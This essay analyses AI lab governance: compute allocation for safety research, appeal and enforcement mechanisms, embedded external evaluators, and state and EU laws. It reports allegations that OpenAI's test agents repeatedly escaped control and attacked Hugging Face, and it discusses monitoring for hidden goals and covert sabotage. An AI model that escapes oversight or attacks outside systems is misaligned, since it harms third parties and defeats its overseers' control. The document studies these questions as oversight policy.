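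According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor has to establish that the compute it can see is going where the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute hidden from the auditor. To check the first, an auditor could pick jobs from the log and compare their code with their labels. To check the second, it could compare the hours in the log with the number of chips the company owns or rents. Lifland argues that even a rule about monitoring needs both checks, because a company could run its models unmonitored on hidden chips. The same argument applies to OpenAI's new system.

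A company could evade the first check by calling capability research something else. It could evade the second by running experiments on another firm's computers, or by having a model it sells to the public do the research and then bringing the results back inside. Some customer traffic would also be hard to inspect because the company had agreed not to keep transcripts. Executives might lie about any of this or not know about it. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect chief executives to check the figures thoroughly if they might be liable for false ones.

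Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think an auditor could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures, which would be enough to confirm that capability research had fallen from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But if the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research in their "before" example. The scheme would be much better at showing that a lab had cut capability research than at showing that it had kept a promise to give its safety team a small share of compute.

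### Who should give up the compute

Even an accurate disclosure would not settle how much compute safety should get or who should get less. In a share-sale filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. More chips for safety therefore mean fewer for customers or for capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to compare taking chips from customers with taking them from capability research.

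The model has one lab, which at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is:

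hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up with every month the lab spends at a given level of capability, because a dangerous model in use has repeated chances to do harm. Step risk comes with each increase in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. Adding about 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves every later hazard, so knowledge gained early lowers the risk for more of the period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, this probability is 75 percent.

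If the compute for safety comes from serving customers, each new level of capability still arrives on the same date, but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Halving the research share, for example, delays the end of the period by about four months. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs the state risk and makes customers wait for better models.

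Gan's hypothetical regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the period. In the model, that value is proportional to the square root of the compute used to provide the services, so cutting the customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.23 percent reduces the value by 1 − √(35.23/45), or 11.5 percent. Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the modeled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

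Customers can get more safety for the same sacrifice if the lab uses its safety compute early. In the best such schedule that Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and has returned to 5 percent by halfway through the growth in capability. This schedule lowers a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, and a 25 percent probability to 14 percent. Total hazard drops by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

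That halving depends heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, along with a judgement that a stricter safety regime would reduce it to 40 percent. Gan modelled this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce that reduction. In this model, a year of safety work with 5 percent of the compute removes almost two thirds of all later hazard. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a year of it would remove about 10 percent, and extra compute would achieve far less. Gan says the numbers follow from the example's judgements and are not estimates.

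The model makes several other assumptions that help produce the 24-point reduction. It assumes that safety knowledge never becomes outdated as AI models get stronger, that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and that half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute. It also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the lab uses its chips, and it represents rivals only through a rule that no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The model is useful for showing how the choices fit together, but a lab would have to defend these assumptions for its own research before citing the 24-point reduction as a reason for its budget.

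Gan's answer about where the computing power for extra safety work should come from depends less on the risk estimate, and is the same whether the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 or 25 percent. It depends mostly on what happens to the research chips once the takeoff period ends. If they can all go to serving customers, finishing late means a large loss, so at the 11.5 percent limit the extra computing power should come from customers' share. If customers can't use them, the loss from delay is much smaller, and some should come from capability research too.

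The best source of additional safety compute also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. Taking one percentage point from a very large research programme barely slows it. Gan finds that once capability research has more than 64 percent of the compute, it is a better source than serving customers, whatever customers could do with the chips later. Anthropic may be above that threshold, in which case its additional safety compute should come from capability research. According to its filing, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

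The calculation depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute slows progress by 29 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt with an exponent of 0.45, which gives 27 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both exponents are modelling choices. Tadepalli used the model to argue that, after accounting for the accompanying growth in research compute, AI explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80 percent.

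The model doesn't determine how much customers should have to give up. If they sacrifice three times as much, or 34.5 percent of the value of their services, Gan's best customer-funded schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 36 percent. Doubling that sacrifice lowers it only to 30 percent. Someone who never uses the lab's products would probably want the largest of these sacrifices, while a customer who relies on them for medical research might not. They could agree on every number in the model and still disagree about how much customers should give up. Daniels and Sabin designed their framework for this kind of limit-setting dispute.

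### Two safety projects and no common unit

A lab faces the same difficulty when it decides which safety projects to fund. NICE compares drugs by cost per quality-adjusted life year, and a lab could try to compare projects by how much compute they use per unit of risk reduced.

Suppose a lab's safety team has 6 million chip-hours left for the year. A project to monitor all the AI agents working inside the company would use 2 million, leaving 4 million for other work. An interpretability project, which studies a model's internal workings to detect hidden goals, would use all 6 million. The team estimates how much each project would lower the probability of a catastrophe over the next ten years. All the figures in this example are made up.

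| | Monitoring | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (chip-hours) | 2 million | 6 million |
| Risk reduction, central estimate | 0.02 points | 0.09 points |
| Chip-hours per 0.01 points, central estimate | 1 million | 0.67 million |
| Risk reduction, low to high | 0.01 to 0.04 points | 0.006 to 0.3 points |
| Chip-hours per 0.01 points if the low estimate is right | 2 million | 10 million |
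| Chip-hours per 0.01 points if the high estimate is right | 0.5 million | 0.2 million |

On the central estimates, interpretability needs a third less compute than monitoring for the same reduction in risk. If the low estimates are right, it needs five times as much compute as monitoring, but if the high estimates are right, it again needs less.

The lab could compare the projects by their average outcomes, weighted by probability, but nobody knows how likely interpretability is to work. Suppose the interpretability project either works and achieves the full 0.3 points, or mostly fails and achieves 0.006. At the central estimate for monitoring, interpretability is the better use of compute only if its chance of working is above about 18 percent. Two researchers who put that chance at 10 and 30 percent would therefore rank the projects differently, and both guesses could be reasonable for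 a method that nobody has tried on models this capable.

NICE has disputes like this too, but it has far more evidence. Researchers running a drug trial can count deaths and ask patients how they feel, and others can repeat the trial. Nobody can run a trial that counts avoided catastrophes. A lab can measure a proxy, such as the share of staged sabotage attempts that a monitor catches. To turn a catch rate of, say, 90 percent into an estimate of reduced risk, the lab must judge how likely real sabotage is, whether a real saboteur would be better at hiding than the staged ones, and whether staff would act on the warning in time. The published estimate would mostly reflect these judgements.

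Gan's unit of safety knowledge comes closest in form to what a lab would need. It would let a lab compare projects by the proportion of all later hazard that each one removes. A project that reduced later hazard by 1 percent would add about 0.01 to S. But Gan set the growth rate of safety knowledge to fit a judgement about a pause, and nobody knows how to measure how much one experiment adds.

Such a unit would also hide some moral questions. "Catastrophe" could mean an engineered pandemic that kills a million people or a permanent loss of human control, and a single probability would count them equally. A lab could weight them, as NICE weights QALYs for severity, but it would have to choose the weights. Nor can the lab simply add together the benefits of separate projects. If interpretability worked well enough to show which models had hidden goals, the lab might need much less monitoring,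 so the value of each project depends on whether the lab funds the other. A project that also made models more capable might even increase the overall risk by making dangerous models arrive sooner.

The table can't settle the invented lab's decision, but the lab could fund the monitoring project now and give the interpretability team 1 million chip-hours for a pilot, stating beforehand what result would justify giving the team the other 5 million. It would keep 3 million in reserve, and by the end of the pilot the two researchers' guesses about the interpretability project's chance of working should be closer together. The lab would use the estimates to show which parts of its decision rested on judgement, much as NICE's committees are supposed to do when a drug falls within the cost-effectiveness range.

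### What the four conditions would require of a compute budget

Applying the four conditions to a compute budget goes well beyond what Daniels and Sabin proposed. A lab would have to explain choices that, as far as outsiders can tell, labs now make much as any company sets a budget.

To meet the publicity condition, a lab would have to publish how it divided its compute, what it counted as safety, and why it chose that division over the main alternatives. Total compute may be a legitimate trade secret, but percentages reveal much less, and an auditor could see the amounts. The most informative disclosure would probably be a list of the largest safety requests the lab turned down and what it used the chips for instead. A reason like "We declined 3 million chip-hours for testing sabotage monitors and used them to shorten waiting times for coding customers" gives people something specific to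 argue with, unlike a statement that the lab invests heavily in safety.

Under the relevance condition, extended to everyone its decisions affect, a lab could cite the risk that a project might reduce, the strength of the evidence, and the benefit that customers or researchers would lose, but not the publicity value of a round number. Rivals' spending is also a weak reason. If every lab justified 6 percent by pointing to the others' 6 percent, none would have to defend the figure with an argument about risk. A lab could still argue that a larger share would make it lose the lead it needs to do useful safety research, but it would have to say how large the loss would be. Tadepalli's and Gan's models suggest that taking a few points from a large research budget reduces speed fairly little.

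The lab would have to hear appeals before it committed all its compute. A safety team that appealed halfway through a long training run would gain as little as a hospital department that appeals after the budget is committed. A lab could hold back part of its compute each quarter for successful appeals and for new evidence, such as a test showing that a monitor misses more than the lab had thought. Staff who want compute can make their own case if managers don't punish them for it. People outside the lab can't name the experiment they need, but they could challenge how the lab defines safety or how much compute it sets aside for safety in total.

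Enforcement would require independent confirmation that the chips went where the lab said, and a consequence for breaking the promise. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had neither. An auditor with access to the logs could have reported each year how much of the promised compute the alignment team had used. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the metrics it published in September, which is a start. But confirming that safety got 6 percent of compute would not show whether 6 percent was enough.

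### A fixed percentage or a case for each project

The simplest commitment a lab could make is to reserve a fixed percentage of its computing power for safety. Outsiders can easily understand it, and a safety team can plan around it. It also protects the team when a late product launch increases demand for chips, because managers can't take the compute without visibly breaking a promise. Badano's worry about hidden pressure on committees applies strongly to budgets, because a lab can shrink the safety share through many small decisions that each look sensible.

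But a lab can meet a percentage target without doing more useful safety work. If it falls short near the end of the year, it can relabel some product work as safety or run experiments that nobody needs. It can also choose a denominator that makes its share look larger, as the contrast between Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent shows. The lab would also need to justify the target itself, since one third has no more obvious basis than 6 percent.

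Deciding case by case would let a lab give people reasons about actual projects, as the relevance condition requires. The lab could also stop funding research that had failed and respond quickly to a new danger. But each safety project would have to compete with uses whose value is much easier to estimate. A product team can roughly forecast revenue, while the interpretability team in the example can't say within a factor of 50 how much risk it would remove. If the lab demanded equally firm numbers from both, it would give the safety project too little computing power because its benefit is uncertain.

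Gan's results give some support to committing in advance. Gan compared 13 versions of how safety research might work and asked what a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing which was true. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the fixed rule raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with the best choice on the same grid of constant shares. In the other three, the increase was as high as 5.9 points. So the classification dispute matters here too, because a lab that doesn't know how much of its safety work speeds up capability can't tell which fixed share to choose.

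A flat percentage also gave up the benefit of acting early. With the same sacrifice from customers, it left the probability of catastrophe at 58 percent, compared with 51 percent under the schedule that started high and declined. If that pattern holds outside the model, a lab that promises a steady 15 percent would do better to promise more now and less later. That promise would need strong enforcement in the first year, when breaking it would be most tempting and most harmful.

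Combining a published minimum with case-by-case decisions seems best. The lab would set a minimum share for work that is clearly about safety, publish a schedule of quarterly amounts, and not count mixed projects toward the minimum. It would decide case by case which projects to fund within the minimum and whether to go above it. To go below it, the lab would have to publish its reason before moving the chips. A good reason might be that several pilots had failed and the safety team had nothing better to run. A rival's new model would not be enough by itself, because a faster race makes safety research more urgent as well as making chips harder to spare.

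## Who could appeal against a lab's decision, and who would enforce the process?

If a lab broke a published minimum for safety compute or a published limit on risk, people outside the lab could do little about it. Almost everyone who now has a formal way to object works for the lab, serves on a body connected to it, or was invited in by the lab.

### The channels that exist now

| Channel | Who may use it | What it can change | When |
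|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports at Anthropic and OpenAI | Employees | The company may investigate and correct a breach | Any time, but a release need not wait |
| Whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage severe risks | The state learns of the danger, and the employee can sue over retaliation | Any time, but a release need not wait |
| Outside review | Organisations the lab has admitted | Nothing directly, though the lab may respond to criticism | During or after the review |
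| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees | It can request an external review, and can refuse approval when Anthropic's case rests partly on marginal risk | Before Anthropic proceeds on such a case, otherwise usually afterwards |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members | It can delay or stop a release | Before release |

Anthropic expanded its policy on reporting breaches in February 2026, adding channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate its scaling policy. OpenAI had expanded its own policy by January. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, ranked OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive at a frontier company. These procedures suit an employee who thinks the company has broken its rules, but are a poor fit for one who thinks the rules allow too much.

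California's SB 53 lets employees whose job is to deal with severe risks take their concerns to the state's Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A product engineer who discovers the same danger doesn't get these specific protections and has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, the trustees would eventually be able to elect a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly. The Trust has no general veto over releases, and its strongest power, choosing directors, works too slowly to affect a release planned for next week.

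OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that power through commitments from the company when they cleared its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, describes the agreement with California as binding.

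It is unclear whether the committee uses this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, argued after the Hugging Face break-in that early signs suggested too little oversight by OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The campaign is not neutral, but outsiders have little evidence to contradict it because they rarely see the committee's reasoning.

None of these channels gives the affected public any standing. OpenAI said it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, days later, but Hugging Face had no formal way to challenge how OpenAI tested its models. The EU's AI Act gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a right to complain to the European Commission about the model's maker, but the Peruvian nurse's hospital isn't one of those companies.

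### An appeal on NICE's model

No lab offers an appeal process like NICE's, so the following design extends Daniels and Sabin's framework. It would apply only to models that cross a deployment threshold.

NICE lets anyone comment on a draft but reserves formal appeals for its consultees. A lab could do the same, and its registered consultees could include hospital associations, operators of power and water networks, consumer groups and the lab's own staff. Some consultees should come from countries where the lab has few customers. Groups that want access to a model should also be able to appeal, such as patients who think a lab has no good reason to withhold a model that speeds up research on their disease.

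The people most exposed to a dangerous model, like the patients whose care a new drug displaces, are scattered, and most don't know they are at risk. A public advocate, paid from a levy on all the labs, could appeal on their behalf. Rival labs could submit evidence but not bring appeals, because they profit from a competitor's delay.

NICE's grounds of appeal would apply to labs fairly easily. An appellant could argue that the lab broke its published rules, reached a conclusion that was unreasonable on the evidence, or acted unfairly, for instance by withholding something that objectors needed. New evidence should also be a ground, since risk estimates for new models go out of date quickly. An appellant couldn't win merely by preferring a lower limit on risk. But somebody must be able to challenge that limit, so the lab should hear separate appeals against it when setting the limit, before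 any model depends on the outcome.

Lindmoor, the fictional lab from earlier, planned to give 120 vetted organisations a model that is good at breaking into computers. Suppose an association of rural hospitals finds that the estimate of harm was based on hospitals installing security repairs within a month, while its members usually take nine. The association appeals on the ground that the conclusion was unreasonable on the evidence. The panel agrees and sends the decision back to Lindmoor, which recalculates the estimate. If the top of the new range is above 0.5 percent, Lindmoor's own rule blocks the release. The panel never has to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question it has no better claim to settle than Lindmoor does.

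The panel would need a chair used to weighing evidence, such as a former judge, along with technical experts and someone who knows the sector at risk. The lab shouldn't be the only one choosing the members. The panel would see the unredacted record, and a cleared expert for the appellant could rerun the tests, as Eisai eventually could with NICE's model.

Release would have to wait until the appeal was decided, or the appeal would be pointless. With NICE's 15 days to appeal, a week to dismiss hopeless cases and three weeks to decide the rest, the process would take 43 days. Anthropic has already delayed training a model by about that long, six weeks, so such a delay isn't unthinkable. It would still be serious in a close race, and when the people waiting include defenders who could use the model to repair their systems. A lab could shorten the delay by running the appeal alongside its final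 tests. The panel could also let a small group of defenders start using the model early if the appeal concerns only wider access.

### Releases that cannot be withdrawn

A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But once the lab has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, and no appeal can retrieve every copy. An appeal against publishing weights therefore has to finish before the lab publishes them.

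It would also help to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw that the lab's tests missed, and that three months of hosted use would reveal such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If the lab waits three months and cancels publication when it finds a flaw, the chance of publishing a flawed model falls from 5 percent to 1 percent (5 percent × 20 percent). This reduction depends on users looking for the right kind of flaw.

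OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows that outside review before a release is feasible. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and asked outside experts to criticise its methods. In the document accompanying the release, it reported which recommendations it had applied and why, which is a good example of how to answer objections. But METR (2025), one of the reviewers, published its own account more than two months after the weights came out, too late for anyone to use it in an appeal. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the published research and a confidential draft. The comparison covered how OpenAI had responded when METR asked for clearer criteria for its thresholds, which an appellant would want to know.

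Releasing a hosted model isn't fully reversible either. Switching it off doesn't undo harm already done, such as an attack on a hospital by criminals who used the model, and customers come to depend on it. NICE's committee hesitated to take pertuzumab away from patients who were used to having it, and a lab would face similar pressure from businesses that had built products on its model. A risky release should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the lab renews it, so that the lab has to justify keeping the model available as well as launching it.

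Some harm happens before a model is released. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model can do, but the break-in also depended on a faulty test environment and poor monitoring.

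Outsiders could challenge a lab's standing rules for training and internal use, such as those on whether models under test may access the internet, and the lab could apply the result of an appeal to every training run. Hearing a separate appeal before each run would be impractical.

### When is a revision an escape?

A lab that revises its policy may be responding to new evidence, as the appeals condition requires, or getting out of a promise that has become burdensome. The two can look alike, as some of Anthropic's smaller changes show.

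In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that a shorter one would produce rushed, lower-quality tests. That seems a reasonable response to experience, and the company disclosed the breach itself. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The exclusion may have been realistic, but the timing made it look as if Anthropic had weakened the standard in order to meet it.

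There was a much larger dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had promoted such commitments before joining it, defended the change. He had always regarded the original policy as a first version of a new kind of risk management, and expected it to change fundamentally as people learned from it. One flaw was that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered demanding requirements, which gave staff the wrong incentives when they judged whether it had.

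Karnofsky also argued that the commitments were meant to lead to regulation. He had earlier suggested that companies include escape clauses in case a careless rival was about to overtake them. The political will to slow AI down had since proved much weaker than he had hoped, and he feared that asking for too much would do harm. He agreed that the public can't leave the matter to companies.

Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the policy differently. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees described it as binding the company. Others said people had chosen careers partly because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust thresholds and safeguards, but not to remove the rule that it would pause if a safeguard was missing. Critics argued that if the promise had always depended on rivals, the company could have said so in the policy. They also pointed out that Karnofsky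 is married to Anthropic's president and stands to gain financially from the company's success. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

The old text partly supports each side. The version in force until February already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the government to act. Anyone who read the policy closely knew about this exception. But it was in a footnote, and it applied only to a particular situation, so it was much narrower than dropping the general rule.

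Karnofsky's reasons are relevant, because a pause that only hands the lead to a careless rival may protect nobody. The change is less convincing as a response to new evidence. Anthropic could foresee a race in 2023, when it wrote the first policy, although the failure of regulation was harder to predict. The timing was also bad, because Anthropic removed the promise when it was most likely to matter. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. A rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks, so the sequence doesn't prove a motive.

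A notice period would make it harder for a lab to escape its own rules, while still letting it revise them. The lab could tighten its rules at once but would have to wait, say, 90 days before weakening them, and it would still apply the old wording to any model it had already trained. Outsiders could appeal during the wait. Anthropic's new policy took effect on 24 February, the day the company published it. Under a 90-day rule it would have taken effect on 25 May, after critics had made their case and Anthropic had answered them. SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change but can apply the change immediately.

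### Reviewers who enter by invitation

Daniels and Sabin accepted voluntary regulation as a form of enforcement, and the labs began trying it in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with external auditors or evaluators.

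Anthropic gave METR this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and shouldn't depend on it financially.

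OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It admitted four organisations, and two of them have published fairly detailed terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
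| Conversations with staff | Free only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance | No published details |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

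Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce does not consider the resulting access comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. Reporting to the committee may be the most valuable of these terms, because the committee can stop a release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its own limitations in public as essential.

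Of the other two, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the voluntary programme but found that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

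In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. In her view, conversations with employees matter because they help assessors find out what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

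The ban on results about internal models is the hardest term to defend. The July break-in came from experimental models, and a lab's most dangerous model is often one it hasn't released. OpenAI could have let Transluce publish its conclusions about such a model without describing its abilities in detail.

The terms of outside review can improve with practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could withdraw partway through for any reason, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some supporting detail without telling readers. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

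In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. METR has acknowledged in its own reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also argued that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

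METR's later conduct somewhat weakens the charge of capture. In November it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but it publicly questioned the company's conclusion that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. That doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could have ignored the finding and can end the arrangement. Doing so would cause a scandal, which is some protection while the press and investors are paying attention. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

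Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that the field was ready for auditing. Auditors check claims against a standard, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. This is a good reason to distrust certificates of safety, but it applies much less to simpler facts, such as whether the filters were on, whether the monitors covered every internal use, and whether the lab allocated its chips as promised.

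### What the laws compel

| Rule | Status | What large developers must do | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
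| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models, test for and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents | European Commission; 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
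| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Write a framework, send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and usually obtain an independent evaluation | No penalty of its own, but following it is a way to show compliance with the Act |

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the nation's first law on frontier developers. The law mainly enforces the publicity condition. It makes a lab state its rules and penalises it for breaking them, but lets the lab decide what the rules are, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a lab to hear an appeal. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban.

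The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A court finding that a lab broke its own safety rules would probably hurt the lab more than the fine. Under the EU's Act, a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, and the Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Europe's arrangement is weaker on publicity, because the fullest reports go to the AI Office and not to the public. Meta declined to sign the code, though the Act still binds it.

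A vague framework is hard to enforce even with a large fine. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported an early test of SB 53. The watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated a high cyber risk, without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could publicise the dispute but couldn't take it to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties. An appeal panel would have been a natural place to settle what the wording meant, ideally before the release.

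### California's suit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, state officials went further than any reviewer could. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding explanations. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board committee is supposed to oversee safety. Bonta argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

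The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous, removed protections while testing them, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI had also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

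The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, possibly because SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Under that definition, losing control of a model generally counts only if somebody dies or is physically injured. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though courts can count violations in other ways. Public nuisance law is potentially more powerful because it lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

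The suit is the closest thing so far to an appeal on the public's behalf. It doesn't need OpenAI's consent, and a judge can compel evidence that Apollo and Transluce can only request. But courts are slow, and the suit came four months after the attack. An official who answers to Californian voters decides whether to sue and on what terms, but an order that made OpenAI's testing safer would protect people everywhere, including the nurse in Peru.

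### Audit levels and private regulators

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance so that the public would know how much an audit had established. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, they have more access, examine more of the organisation and rely less on what the company chooses to show them. At the top level, they would check continuously with methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive them, which nobody can yet do properly. Brundage and colleagues recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier companies and the next as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

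Levels would help readers distinguish a six-week pilot from long-term access, which labs can otherwise describe in much the same words. But they would also give auditors who want more work a reason to award high ratings, because a company can hire the auditor most likely to give it one. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting there, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Independent auditors would be especially hard to find for AI labs because few people can do the work, and many of them have worked at a lab or might want to.

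In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed giving private organisations more power than auditors have. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum risk of a particular accident. It would then license private regulators whose methods could achieve that outcome, and require every lab to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would write the detailed rules and inspect the labs, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed. Private regulators could pay for expertise that ministries struggle to hire, and could change their methods faster than a legislature can change the law. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the labs the proposal would regulate.

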